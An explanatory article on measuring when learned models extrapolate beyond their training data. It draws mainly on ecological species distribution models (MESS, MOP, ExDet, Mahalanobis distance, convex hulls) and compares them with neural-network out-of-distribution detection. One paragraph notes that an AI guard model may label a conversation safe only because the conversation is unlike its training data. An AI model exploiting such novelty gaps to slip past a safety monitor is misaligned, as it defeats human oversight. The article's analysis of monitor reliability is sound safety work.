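# Detecting when a learned model is extrapolating: ecological forecasting, neural networks and AI safety judgments

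## What it means for a learned model to extrapolate

A learned model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples by adjusting it until its outputs roughly match the known outcomes. The fitted function returns an output for any input. It extrapolates when it makes a prediction for an input that the examples do not cover. A score of 0.8 may be based on a thousand similar examples or on none, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. Ecologists, who use learned models to predict where plants and animals can live, have spent decades developing ways to measure how far a prediction lies from the data used to fit the model. Machine-learning researchers have built similar tools for neural networks.

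Glossy privet (*Ligustrum lucidum*), for example, is a tree native to China. European gardeners began planting it in 1794, and it now grows on every continent except Antarctica. *Predicting current and future global distribution of invasive Ligustrum lucidum W.T. Aiton* (Montti, Velazco and colleagues, 2021) started from 5,822 records of the tree to predict where it could spread next. The researchers discarded unreliable and duplicate records, then thinned the remaining 1,959 to 957 so that heavily surveyed environments would not dominate. The records didn't cover places without privet, so the researchers represented these with an equal number of pseudo-absences, which are random points 50 km away from the records.

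Ecologists later fitted six algorithms to these data, from ordinary regression to random forests, and plotted the habitat suitability each predicted for combinations of annual mean temperature and annual rainfall. The data constrained all six to similar values within the range of conditions covered, but the predictions often diverged outside that range. Three of the algorithms (a generalized additive model, a random forest, and Maxent, a method popular in ecology) unrealistically predicted rising suitability in extreme heat and rain. A Gaussian process and a support vector machine predicted moderately high suitability for a range of climates far from any in the data. These predictions depended heavily on how each algorithm happens to continue a curve past the last data point, which is unrelated to the biology of privet.

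A good test score also doesn't show which model to trust when models diverge. *Field validation of multiple species distribution models shows variation in performance* checked several models against field samples from the edge of the invasive range of the mosquito *Aedes albopictus*. Where the models disagreed, Maxent and a generalized additive model were the most consistently accurate, even though the additive model had scored lower than the machine-learning methods on data held back from fitting.

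### Predictor space and representations

All of these are species distribution models. *Species Distribution Models* (Elith and Leathwick, 2009) defines one as a model that relates records of a species at known locations to the environmental or spatial characteristics of those locations. *Species Distribution Modeling for Machine Learning Practitioners* (Beery, Cole and colleagues, 2021) describes this in machine learning terms as two steps. A look-up *h* takes a location *x* and returns a list of measurements, *h(x)*, such as mean temperature and rainfall. A function *f* then turns the list into a score between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts *f* so that *f(h(x))* is near 1 where the species is present and near 0 where it is absent. Ecologists often read the score as habitat suitability, and it is usually not the probability that the species is there.

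The measurements are the axes of *predictor space* (ecologists call it environmental space), and every location is a point in it. A model with only environmental inputs doesn't use latitude or longitude once *h* has looked up a location's measurements, so it gives two valleys with the same temperature and rainfall the same score even if an ocean lies between them.

Distance on a map is a poor guide to whether a model is extrapolating. Dreyer, Higuchi and Silva (2019), in *Ligustrum lucidum W. T. Aiton (broad-leaf privet) demonstrates climatic niche shifts*, compared the climates that privet occupies in China with those it occupies in seven invaded regions. By their measure, about 32% of the climate it occupies on the west coast of North America was new relative to China, compared with 98.5% on the east coast. Only the west coast passed their test of similarity to the native range. A model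 fitted only to Chinese records would therefore extrapolate far more on the east coast than on the west coast.

Conversely, places close together on the map can be far apart in predictor space. Holcomb, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated density of Borrelia burgdorferi sensu stricto-infected Ixodes scapularis nymphs*, modeled how common the Lyme disease bacterium is in young blacklegged ticks across the eastern United States. Lawrence County, South Dakota, is forested, cooler and wetter than the prairie counties around it. The model estimated that 21% of these ticks were infected there, compared with 3 to 10% in much of the northern Great Plains.

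Training data cover only part of that space. The *training support* is the part they cover well enough to inform a prediction, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. Elith and Leathwick consider prediction within the sampled environments usually reliable enough for decisions, if the data and model are reasonable and the correlations between variables stay stable. They call prediction to new environments "inherently risky", because no observation in the training data directly supports it. "Well enough" is imprecise, and the boundary of the support depends on how novelty is measured.

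A neural network usually takes in pixels or text, rather than a table of temperature and rainfall, and computes a list of internal numbers called activations. This list is the network's *representation* of the input, and a final layer turns it into an answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier as a feature extractor followed by a classification layer, which is almost exactly the ecologists' *h* followed by *f*. So it makes sense to ask whether a representation lies near those the training data produced, just as an ecologist asks whether a climate lies near those in the training data.

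The parallel is weak in one respect, because an ecologist picks the axes of predictor space and can name them, whereas the axes of a representation come out of training. Training rewards only features that help with the task. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The dogs' representations overlapped heavily with those of the cats because nothing in the task had required features that separate the two, so an animal absent from training produced an ordinary-looking representation. Species distribution models can fail in the same way. Without soil data, a model places a salt flat and a meadow with the same weather at the same point in predictor space.

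### Four questions that are easy to merge

People who worry that a model is unreliable may be asking whether the input is novel, whether the prediction is wrong, whether the model is uncertain, or whether the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. Each question requires different evidence. Anyone who has the training inputs can check for novelty before the outcome is known, but checking for error requires the true outcome. Uncertainty is estimated from the model, for instance from how evenly it spreads probability over the possible labels. Detecting a changed relation requires outcomes gathered after the change.

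A model may be less accurate on novel inputs, but it can still get some of them right and some familiar ones wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened test photographs step by step and ran them through an image classifier. It labeled 93.7% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. At a factor of four, the classifier still recognized a washed-out cat, although it had mislabeled an unaltered photograph of a frog.

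Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a safety monitor by the errors it catches, and that detecting novel inputs is only a proxy for catching errors. That seems correct when scoring monitors on labeled test data. But the labels aren't yet available when a monitor is in use, which is why researchers try to detect novelty. Also, a correct answer on an input that the training data doesn't support is weak evidence that the model's next answer on such an input will be correct.

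Uncertainty differs from extrapolation because it concerns the choice among answers the model already has. Li and colleagues looked at photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, that show several objects at once. Networks trained on ImageNet were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet photographs, because more than one label fits, even though the pictures come from the distribution the networks had learned. Yet the networks' uncertainty about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the training classes, was indistinguishable from their uncertainty about ordinary inputs. More data of the same kind would not make uncertainty a better sign of extrapolation. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, a classifier's uncertainty about its own parameters would shrink to nothing, but a photograph of an airplane would still fall outside its training distribution.

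The same gap appears on the tick model's map. Holcomb and colleagues found new combinations of climate conditions throughout the Great Plains and along the Gulf Coast. Most of those areas also had wide uncertainty intervals, as one would hope, but western Texas, Kansas and Nebraska did not. A reader who took a narrow interval as a sign of good support would be misled there. The narrow intervals may be partly a result of arithmetic, because the model's estimates are low along the western edge of the Plains, and in a model of this type the same underlying spread produces a narrower interval as the percentage approaches zero. One nearby result gives some reason to doubt the estimates. In Thurston County, Nebraska, one of only three Great Plains counties with any test results, 46.2% of the ticks tested were infected, but the model estimated 10.9%. That is a single county, and it was in the training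 data, so it cannot show how far off the estimates are for other counties.

The relation between inputs and outcome can change without affecting either the novelty of the inputs or the model's uncertainty. Suppose a disease that kills privet reaches a valley whose temperature and rainfall are well within the range of the training data. The disease doesn't change these inputs, so the model returns the same score with the same confidence. The prediction may still be correct. If the chance of finding privet in such valleys falls from nine in ten to six in ten, most predictions of "present" will still be right.

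Real cases are usually harder to classify. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, followed a widely used system that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. The new disease may have broken the old link between vital signs and sepsis. But the hospitals had also canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more alerts may have been the right response. Wong and colleagues did not measure the system's accuracy, so we can't tell from the alert counts which explanation is right. It is similarly unclear why privet grows in warmer and wetter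 places abroad than in China. It may always have been able to tolerate them, or it may have spread into them because it left its natural enemies behind.

### Eight sites

An invented data set, small enough to check by hand, illustrates the different kinds of novelty. It has five training sites and three new sites, P, Q and R.

| Site | Temperature (°C) | Rainfall (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 500 |
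| Training | 14 | 500 |
| Training | 18 | 800 |
| Training | 22 | 1,100 |
| Training | 26 | 1,100 |
| P | 16 | 700 |
| Q | 32 | 1,100 |
| R | 24 | 550 |

P is unremarkable. Both its temperature and its rainfall fall between those of the training sites at 14 °C and 18 °C.

Q is 6 °C hotter than the hottest training site, but its rainfall equals that of the two wettest. This is *range novelty*, which means that at least one variable lies outside its range in the training data. MESS, a score that ecologists use widely, detects this kind of novelty.

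R's temperature of 24 °C and rainfall of 550 mm are each within the training range, but the combination is new. Both training sites above 20 °C get 1,100 mm of rain, and the only sites about as dry as R are at 10 °C and 14 °C. No training site is both hot and dry, so R is an example of *combination novelty*. *Intraspecific Niche Evolution in a Drought Deciduous Shrub* also distinguishes novelty in single variables from novelty in their combinations, calling them univariate and multivariate novelty. The distinction matters in practice because the check on single variables is easy to pass. In *Present and Future Climatic Suitability of Castilleja tenuiflora in Mexico*, which projects where a plant could live under climate change, most of the future area stayed within the training range of each of seven variables. The study warns that the combinations may still be unfamiliar. It also treats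 novelty as one more sign of uncertainty, rather than as a pass-or-fail test of a projection.

Q and R pose different problems. Suppose a species lives at the three warmest training sites and not at the other two. The rules "present above 15 °C" and "present above 600 mm" both fit all five sites perfectly. Both predict "present" at P. At R they contradict each other, and the training data can't show which is right, because heat and rain went together at every site. At Q both rules again predict "present", but the training data support neither rule at 32 °C, which might be hot enough to kill the species. Comparing several models would reveal the problem at R but miss it at Q, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems that the training data support a prediction.

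It can also be unclear whether a model's training data support its judgment that something is safe. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) separates three checks on a network that helps aircraft land: whether the camera image is plausible, whether the output looks odd, and whether the network's representation contains the features that its prediction is known to depend on. An image can look valid and yield a confident prediction while those features are absent, in which case the study's method would discard the prediction. The same problem arises with a guard model, which labels conversations with an AI system as safe or unsafe. It may return "safe" because a conversation resembles thousands that people had marked harmless, or because the conversation is unlike anything in its training data and happens not to trigger an "unsafe" label.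 The label is the same in both cases, so anyone relying on it would first want to know whether similar cases informed it.

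## Values outside the training range

The simplest check for extrapolation is to note the lowest and highest value of each variable in the training data, then see whether each new value falls between them. With two variables, these limits form a rectangle in predictor space, and with more they form a box. This check detects range novelty, as at site Q.

Ecologists first used such a box to predict where species live. BIOCLIM, the first software package for species distribution modeling, became available in January 1984, according to *The Origins of Modern Species Distribution Modelling* (2025). *BIOCLIM* (2018), by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, notes that many studies still use the 19 climate variables developed for the package. Elith explains in *Predicting distributions of invasive species* (2013) that such envelope methods draw the box around the places where a species occurs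 and ignore where it is absent. BIOCLIM bases its prediction on the most limiting variable, so ideal rainfall can't make up for unsuitable heat.

Suppose again that a species lives at the three warmest of the five training sites. Its box runs from 18 to 26 °C and from 800 to 1,100 mm. P, Q and R all fall outside the box, so an envelope model would treat all three as unsuitable, although for Q this is a guess.

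A box around all five training sites, whether or not the species lives there, runs from 10 to 26 °C and from 500 to 1,100 mm. P is now inside and Q is outside, but "outside" means only that the model has no data there. In *The art of modelling range-shifting species*, Elith, Kearney and Phillips (2010) used the envelope to identify conditions outside the training range, with the multivariate environmental similarity surface, or MESS. They recalled in *10th Anniversary Volume 1* (2020) that they had started the work around 2008 because ecologists were increasingly using species distribution models for climate change and invasive species.

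### The MESS score

MESS compares a new place with a reference set, usually the training data. For each variable, let *p* be the value at the new place, *min* and *max* the lowest and highest reference values, and *f* the percentage of reference values below *p*. The score has four cases, which *Digital soil mapping including additional point sampling in Posses ecosystem services pilot watershed* sets out in order to judge how well soil samples covered a Brazilian watershed:

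| *f* | Score for the variable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 × (*p* − *min*) / (*max* − *min*) |
| Above 0, up to 50 | 2*f* |
| Above 50, below 100 | 2 × (100 − *f*) |
| 100 | 100 × (*max* − *p*) / (*max* − *min*) |

A place's MESS score is the lowest score among its variables. A variable scores 100 at the median of the training values and approaches zero toward either end of their range. Beyond the range, the score is negative, and its size is the distance past the limit as a percentage of the training range. A score of −100 therefore means that a variable lies one training range past the limit.

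| Site | *f*, temperature | Score | *f*, rainfall | Score | MESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Q | 100 | −37.5 | 60 | 80 | −37.5 |
| R | 80 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

P is warmer than two of the five training sites and wetter than two, so both variables score 80. Q is 6 °C outside the training range, which is 37.5% of the range's 16 °C width. R scores 40, which is reassuring even though R's combination of values is novel, because MESS assesses each variable separately.

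Inside the training range, the formula counts how many training values lie on each side of the new one, regardless of their distance, but outside the range it measures how far away the new value is. Because these scales differ, scores of 40 and −40 don't represent equal distances inside and outside the range.

Ties cause a smaller problem. Suppose 80% of training sites have no snow, and the new place has none either. No training value is below zero, so *f* is 0 and the variable scores 0, right at the edge of novelty, even though having no snow is the most common condition in the data. The code by Rossi, Hijmans and colleagues, in *R/extrapol_mess.R*, counts training values equal to the new one as below it, which gives *f* = 80 and a score of 40. How ties are counted rarely matters for finely measured variables such as temperature, but two programs can give different scores for a variable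 with many repeated values.

### The choice of reference data

Elith, Kearney and Phillips tried MESS on the cane toad, which has been spreading across Australia since 1935. They had 1,183 presence records, 451 absence records and eight climate variables. Some models used the recorded absences, and others used background points, which are random locations that represent the available environments. These points came either from areas the toad could have reached or from the whole continent.

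The recorded absences came from a fairly small part of Australia, and models fitted to them had to extrapolate the most, even under the current climate. Some of these models predicted toads along the southern coast, where models fitted to background points did not. The researchers used the MESS maps to find where they most needed to examine a model's predictions. They also suggested using the MESS score to mask areas where predictions can't be trusted, or as a measure of uncertainty. Whether the score tracks error well enough for these uses has to be tested.

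Adding background points can widen the training range without necessarily adding evidence. The data contained no toads from the far north of the Northern Territory, probably because nobody had surveyed that remote area, since local knowledge suggested that toads lived there. Background points covered it anyway, so its hot, humid climate fell within the training range, and the more flexible models learned that toads avoid such places. Elith and colleagues say these models fitted the data correctly but the data were misleading. A range check can't detect this problem because it treats random background points the same as surveyed sites.

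### Why a place gets a warning

A negative score doesn't show which variable is outside the training range, so software often adds a second map showing which variable has the lowest score at each place. At Q this is temperature, so a user can look at how the model responds to temperature near 26 °C and judge whether it is sensible to extend that response to 32 °C.

MESS is the lowest score on any variable, so it also doesn't show how many variables are out of range. A place that scores −20 on temperature alone would have the same MESS as one that scores −20 on each of temperature, rainfall and seasonality. The *r.mess* tool in GRASS, an open-source mapping program, can also count the negative scores and add them up, which would give totals of −20 and −60 for these two places. Its documentation compares the climate of protected areas in Kenya and Uganda with that of the whole region. The protected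 areas cover most of the range of temperature, rainfall and rainfall seasonality, but northern Kenya has conditions that none of them contain.

Researchers can easily revert to the envelope's older meaning, the range of climates a species can tolerate. *Global Color Variation in Giant Hornet Vespa mandarinia* takes negative MESS scores as a sign that a future climate may exceed what the hornet can tolerate. A negative score alone shows only that the reference data contain no such climate, and the hornet might do well there. The study also describes a score of 100 as complete consistency with the reference conditions, but a place scores 100 whenever each of its variables is at its median in the training data, even if no training site resembles it.

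### Mobility-oriented parity

In *Constraints on interpretation of ecological niche models*, Owens, Campbell and colleagues (2013) named prediction at values outside the training range *strict extrapolation*. They tested several algorithms on a virtual species, whose true requirements were known, and on two studies members of their group had published. Every algorithm extrapolated strictly in every case and produced biologically unrealistic responses.

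Their alternative to MESS, mobility-oriented parity (MOP), marks every place where at least one variable falls outside its training range. It also measures how far a place's conditions lie from the most similar training conditions, rather than from the middle of the data. *Package 'mop'*, the manual by Cobos, Owens and colleagues, gives the nearest 1% of training points as the default. With 10,000 training points, MOP averages the distances in predictor space from the new place to the 100 closest points.

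The original version converted these distances to a similarity between 0 and 1 and gave 0 to every case of strict extrapolation. A place one degree hotter than the training range therefore scored the same as one twenty degrees hotter.

The conversion also makes a place's score depend on which other places are in the analysis. Suppose a place is at distance 2 from its nearest training conditions and the farthest place on the map is at distance 4. Dividing by the largest distance gives a dissimilarity of 0.5. If someone extends the map to include a desert at distance 20, the first place's score drops to 0.1, although neither its climate nor the training data has changed. A fixed cutoff on the score therefore represents different distances on different maps. In the current software, rescaling is optional and off by default, and the manual warns against comparing rescaled values from runs that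 used different percentages of the training data.

Cobos's *Detailed multivariate comparisons of environments with mobility oriented parity* describes a further extension that shows which variables are out of range and in which direction. Knowing the direction helps in judging a prediction. If predicted suitability has already fallen close to zero by the hot end of the training data, a prediction of "unsuitable" somewhere hotter is fairly believable. If suitability is still rising at that point, the model has not captured the upper temperature limit that every species has.

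### What models return beyond the range

A model still has to return something for Q. Suppose its predicted suitability rises by 0.05 per degree and reaches 0.7 at 26 °C, the hottest training site. There are four common ways to continue:

- **Extend the curve.** Six more degrees add 0.3, so Q gets 1.0.
- **Clamp it.** The model treats any temperature above 26 °C as if it were 26 °C, and Q gets 0.7.
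- **Fade it.** Maxent can subtract the difference between the extended and clamped predictions from the clamped one. Q gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- **Return zero.** The model predicts no suitability anywhere outside the range.

Predictions outside the training range can run from perfect habitat to none, and the training data provide no basis for choosing among them. Elith and colleagues recommend curves whose behavior past the data is known in advance, such as splines that continue as straight lines or stay constant. These curves prevent wild predictions but can still be wrong. For example, a curve that stays constant at a high value past the warmest training data implies that the species can survive any amount of heat.

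The shape of the curve just inside the limit matters as much as the rule for continuing it. Elith and colleagues fitted Maxent to the toad data twice, once with its usual flexibility and once with a smoother curve, then predicted a much hotter climate. Because the true outcome could not be observed, they compared the predictions with those of a separate model built from the toad's physiology. With background points from reachable areas, the flexible version's correlation with the physiological model was 0.30, and the smooth version's was 0.78. The flexible version had fitted a drop in suitability at high temperatures, probably because the north was unsurveyed, and applied it to the hotter climate. Yet it had done slightly better on held-out data from the present, with an AUROC (here, the chance that a model scores a random presence above a random background point) of 0.82 against 0.79. Agreement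 with another model is weaker evidence than agreement with observations, but the physiological model used no distribution data and predicted the toad's known occurrences well.

None of these rules measures how far an input is outside the training range. A clamped model returns 0.7 at both 27 °C and 47 °C. Returning zero is arguably worse, because users may take the zero as evidence that the species can't live there. Fading comes closest to a warning, but the reduction depends on the slope of the curve. If the curve is flat at 26 °C, the extended and clamped predictions are the same, so nothing fades however hot the place is. A user who wants safe outputs and a record of which ones lack support needs a rule like clamping and a separate measure like MESS.

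### Hard cases for the box

One extreme record can stretch the box over a large empty region. If a sixth training site is recorded at 40 °C and 800 mm, perhaps because of a faulty thermometer, Q's temperature is above five of the six training values and its MESS score rises from −37.5 to 33. A single outlier raises the score less when there are more training sites. If 1,000 sites lie between 10 and 26 °C and one lies at 40 °C, Q's temperature of 32 °C scores only 0.2, but anyone who checks only for negative scores would still accept Q.

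Trimming extreme values is a common remedy. *Niche Conservatism Shapes Invasion Patterns of Opuntia Species*, a study of invasive prickly pears, dropped the highest and lowest 0.5% of native-range values for each variable before calculating MESS. With 1,001 records, this removes about five from each end, including the faulty one. It also removes genuine records from the hottest and coldest places where the plant grows, which are the most informative about its limits. MOP's averaging gives some protection without discarding any records. If a new place is at 40 °C, the same temperature as the faulty record, and the next nine nearest records are all at 26 °C, the average distance to the nearest ten is 12.6 °C, even though the distance to the nearest one is zero.

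MESS can miss a gap in the middle of the training range. Suppose the training sites are at 10, 11, 12, 24, 25 and 26 °C. A place at 18 °C scores 100 for temperature because half the sites are colder and half are warmer, yet the nearest one is 6 °C away. Q is also 6 °C from its nearest training site but scores −37.5. There is some reason for the difference, since data on both sides of a gap constrain a smooth curve better than data on one side. But if a species thrives only between 15 and 21 °C, all six sites would lack it, and a model would probably predict absence at 18 °C too. MOP detects the gap, since the average distance to the nearest two sites is 6 °C at 18 °C and 0.5 °C at 11.5 °C.

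The last difficulty is that MESS counts variables that don't affect the species. Suppose the data include soil pH, which runs from 5 to 7 at the training sites and is 9 at P. The pH score is −100, so P's MESS falls from 80 to −100, even if the species grows equally well at any pH. Because MESS takes the lowest score, a single out-of-range variable makes it negative, and with thousands of variables, at least one is almost certain to be out of range. Petitpierre and Scherrer's *ecospat.mess* function accepts a weight for each variable, such as its importance in the model.

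Weights help when the model ignores pH. But a variable that is irrelevant to the species can still affect the prediction if the model has picked up a chance correlation, and then the warning at P is justified. Elith notes that envelope methods have this problem too. The importance weights can also mislead, because they come from the training data. A plant may grow equally well anywhere between pH 5 and 7 and die at pH 9. A model trained only on pH 5 to 7 would give pH a low importance, so the weighted score would discount the one variable that matters at P.

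## Familiar values in new combinations

Weighting the variables doesn't help when familiar values appear in a new combination. At site R, for example, the heat and the dryness are each familiar, but no training site has both.

A test that scores each variable separately can't detect a new combination of familiar values. Suppose the training sites at 14 °C and 26 °C swapped their rainfall. The training data would then include a site at 26 °C and 500 mm, which is close to R. But the list of temperatures and the list of rainfalls would stay the same, so the test would give every place, including R, the same score as before. This applies to MESS, which takes the lowest of the separate scores, and to any test that adds or averages them.

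Adding a derived variable can sometimes let a range test detect a new combination. Rainfall divided by temperature ranges from 35.7 to 50 mm per degree at the training sites and is 22.9 at R, so adding this ratio would lower R's MESS from 40 to −90. But someone has to think of the ratio in advance, and the 19 BIOCLIM variables form 171 pairs.

### Climates without a modern counterpart

Pollen records show that late in the last ice age, parts of North America had plant communities unlike any that exist today, with spruce growing among hardwoods such as ash. *Novel Climates, No-Analog Communities, and Ecological Surprises* (Williams and Jackson, 2007) links these communities to climates that also have no modern counterpart, with larger temperature differences between summer and winter. Summers that warm and winters that cold can each be ordinary somewhere on Earth today even if no place has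 both. A model fitted to where spruce and ash grow now has no data from such a climate.

Such a climate may still suit a species. Zurell, Elith and Schröder (2012), in *Predicting to new environments*, describe "truncated niches", where the data lack some of the conditions in which a species could live. If the climate changes, those conditions may become available. R might be good habitat for a species that today lives only in hot, wet places.

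To test how models handle this situation, Zurell and colleagues simulated a species that prefers moderate temperatures and becomes more common as woodland cover increases. They drew 1,000 samples that covered the full range of both variables but left out some combinations. A generalized additive model continued its fitted trend into the gap. Boosted regression trees, which combine many small decision trees, repeated the value from the last sampled conditions, which was inaccurate where woodland cover was high. The problem did not appear in the usual plots, because they show the effect of one variable while holding the others at their averages, where the model worked reasonably well.

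The same two methods also gave similar maps of where black grouse live in Switzerland today, but quite different maps for a much warmer 2100. The 2100 maps differed mainly in places with novel conditions. This disagreement shows that the data no longer constrained the models there, but it doesn't show how wrong either model is, because nobody can check the 2100 maps yet.

### A distance that allows for correlation

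In the training data, hotter sites are also wetter. A measure of combination novelty has to use this relation, and the *Mahalanobis distance* does so. It measures how far a point is from the mean of the data, in units that allow for the spread of each variable and the correlation between them. Etherington (2019), in *Mahalanobis distances and ecological niche modelling*, gives the formula as

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

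where *x* is the new point, *m* is the mean of the training data and *S* is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable varies and how much each pair varies together.

The five training sites have a mean of 18 °C and 800 mm. The variance is 40 for temperature and 90,000 for rainfall, and their covariance is 1,800, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.95. If *t* and *r* are a place's differences from the mean temperature and rainfall, the formula becomes

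D² = 0.25*t*² − 0.01*tr* + *r*²/9,000

The middle term, which contains the correlation, lowers the distance when a place is both hotter and wetter than average, which is the usual pattern in the training data, and raises it when a place is hotter but drier. R is 6 °C hotter and 250 mm drier than the mean, so its squared distance is 9 + 15 + 6.9 = 30.9. The squared distance is exactly 2 for each of the four outer training sites and 0 for the middle one.

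R would look ordinary if we ignored the correlation. Dividing each squared difference by that variable's variance and adding the results gives 1.6 for R, which is less than the 2.6 for each of the training sites at 10 °C and 26 °C.

### ExDet

In *Here be dragons*, Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) used this distance to build ExDet (extrapolation detection), which separates range novelty from combination novelty. It computes up to two scores for each place.

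The *range score* is the sum of the range violations across all variables. For each variable, ExDet divides the distance past the training limit by the width of the training range and makes the result negative. A variable inside its range adds zero. The *r.mess* tool can report the same total of negative scores, but as a percentage instead of a fraction.

If the range score is zero, ExDet computes the *combination score*, which is the place's Mahalanobis distance from the training mean divided by the largest such distance in the training data. A score above 1 means that the place is farther from the mean than any training point, which indicates combination novelty.

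| Site | Range score | Squared distance | ExDet result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Q | −0.375 | 17.0 | −0.375 |
| R | 0 | 30.9 | 15.5 |

R, which passed MESS with a score of 40, is now clearly novel, with a score of 15.5. Bouchet, in *R/ExDet.R*, and Schlaepfer, in separate code, both calculate this ratio from squared distances, which is what the standard function in the programming language R returns. With unsquared distances, R would score 3.9, so the score of 15.5 doesn't mean that R is 15 times as far away. The boundary at 1 is the same either way.

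Users can also misread low scores. Only a place exactly at the training mean has a combination score of zero, and the documentation for GRASS's *r.exdet* treats everything from 0 to 1 as similar to the training data. *Intraspecific Niche Evolution in a Drought Deciduous Shrub*, however, describes a score of zero as the sign of familiar conditions.

The software can also identify the most influential variable, which for a new combination is the one whose removal reduces the distance by the largest percentage. At R, removing temperature reduces the squared distance by 97.8%, and removing rainfall reduces it by 97.1%. Temperature is therefore the most influential variable, but the near tie is more informative than the ranking because the novelty comes from the combination of the two values.

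New combinations of familiar values can cover much of a map. Mesgaran and colleagues modeled *Acacia cyclops*, an Australian shrub that people have introduced to many other countries. In their global projection, 10,785 points fell within the training range of every variable, and 6,617 of these (61%) had combinations that departed from the correlations in the training data. Checking each variable's range separately would have missed all 6,617. But when *Quo Vadis, Orthotrichum pulchellum?* projected a model of a moss across Europe, new combinations were negligible. Neither result shows how often the predictions were wrong.

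*From here and now to there and then* (Bouchet, Miller and colleagues, 2019) recommends ExDet as a standard check for models of whale and dolphin density. It also notes that ExDet looks for new combinations only when every variable is within its training range. Scores can therefore jump at the edge of a range. A place at 26 °C and 500 mm has a combination score of 25, worse than R. At 26.1 °C it is just outside the temperature range, so it gets only a range score, which is −0.006. Someone who compared only the sizes of these scores would wrongly conclude that warming by 0.1 °C had made the place almost familiar.

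The boundary also depends on one training point, the most extreme. If we add a sixth training site at 26 °C and 500 mm, R's combination score falls from 15.5 to 0.55. That is reasonable if the record is correct, because R then resembles a training site, but a typing error would have the same effect. The boundary also tends to widen as the sample grows. For two normally distributed variables, the largest squared distance is typically about 9 among 100 sites and about 18 among 10,000, so a place can become "familiar" just because researchers collected more data from the same climates. *Application of AI in Tablet Development*, a 2026 study of pharmaceutical tablets, sets its cutoff for a related measure, leverage, at the 95th percentile of the training data rather than the maximum. That cutoff is more stable, but 5% of the training points then count as extrapolation.

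### Turning distances into probabilities

Squared Mahalanobis distances grow with the number of variables, even when nothing is unusual. In Etherington's simulations of normally distributed data, the median was 1.40 with two variables, 3.38 with four and 7.34 with eight. A squared distance of 7 would therefore be high with two variables but ordinary with eight.

Ecologists can put these distances on a common scale by converting them to probabilities. If the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, the squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with *n* degrees of freedom, where *n* is the number of variables. But the 1993 paper by Clark, Dunn and Smith that brought the method into habitat modeling incorrectly gave the degrees of freedom as *n* − 1. Etherington found the same error in later papers and in a popular software package, *adehabitat*.

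With two variables, a point from the distribution has a 37% chance of having a squared distance above 2. Using one degree of freedom instead of two lowers this to 16%, so an ecologist who uses the probability as a measure of habitat suitability would rate a place at that distance much less suitable than it is. Etherington demonstrated this with an imaginary plant whose true requirements he had set. With 200 simulated observations, the correct calculation recovered the true habitat suitability almost perfectly, while the erroneous one underestimated it.

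The error did not harm most earlier studies because they only ranked places or split them at a threshold, and the error doesn't change the order. But it matters when the cutoff is a fixed probability. The squared distance that only 2.5% of points should exceed is 7.4 with two degrees of freedom but 5.0 with one, so the error would produce too many warnings.

Even the corrected probability for R, about 1 in 5 million, is only as reliable as the assumption of normality and the estimates of the mean and covariance. Five training sites are too few to support a probability that small, though they are enough to conclude that R is unlike them.

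### Bins, hulls and leverage

Other methods draw the boundary without an ellipse around the mean. Zurell and colleagues divide each variable's training range into bins and treat a place as novel if no training point shares its combination of bins. This method, called *environmental overlap*, makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but the result depends on the number of bins. With one bin per variable, the method is the same as the box of training ranges, so P and R both pass. With two, only R is novel. With five, the default, both are novel, because no training site shares P's combination of bins, even though P lies between two similar sites. More data would fix this for P, but six variables with five bins each make 15,625 combinations. The result is also only yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a climate unlike any in the data.

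A *convex hull* is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the training points. With two variables, it is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, by the political scientists King and Zeng (2006), defines interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it. A point is inside if it is a weighted average of training points, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. P is inside, with two-thirds of the weight on the site at 18 °C and one-sixth each on the sites at 10 °C and 14 °C. R is outside because an average rainfall of 550 mm requires most of the weight to be on the two driest sites, which are also the coldest, so the average temperature can't exceed 15 °C.

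King and Zeng showed that a computer can search for such weights directly, without first working out the shape of the hull. They used this method to examine the common political science question of what would happen if a country changed its form of government. An autocratic Poland in 1990 was inside the hull, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 was outside because no autocracy in the data resembled Canada in other respects. When they switched every full democracy to an autocracy and vice versa, only 28.4% of the 5,814 cases, each a country in one year, fell within the hull. Most of the cases therefore combined real countries and real forms of government in new ways.

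They also proved an upper limit on how much two models can disagree, which grows with distance from the data. Suppose two models agree at the center of the data and neither model's prediction changes by more than 0.05 per degree. Six degrees away, their predictions can differ by up to 0.6. The models may still agree at that distance, and they may agree on a wrong answer.

A convex hull test treats the space between training points as supported by the data, however wide the gap. It is also suited only to small numbers of variables, because with many variables almost every new point falls outside the hull.

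*Leverage* depends on the model as well as the data. In linear regression, it is the variance of the prediction at a place divided by the variance of the noise. A place counts as extrapolation if its leverage exceeds the highest among the training points. For a regression on temperature and rainfall alone, this test is equivalent to ExDet's combination score, because leverage equals 1/*N* + D²/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of training points. The highest training leverage is 0.7, so R, at 7.9, counts as extrapolation and P, at 0.23, does not.

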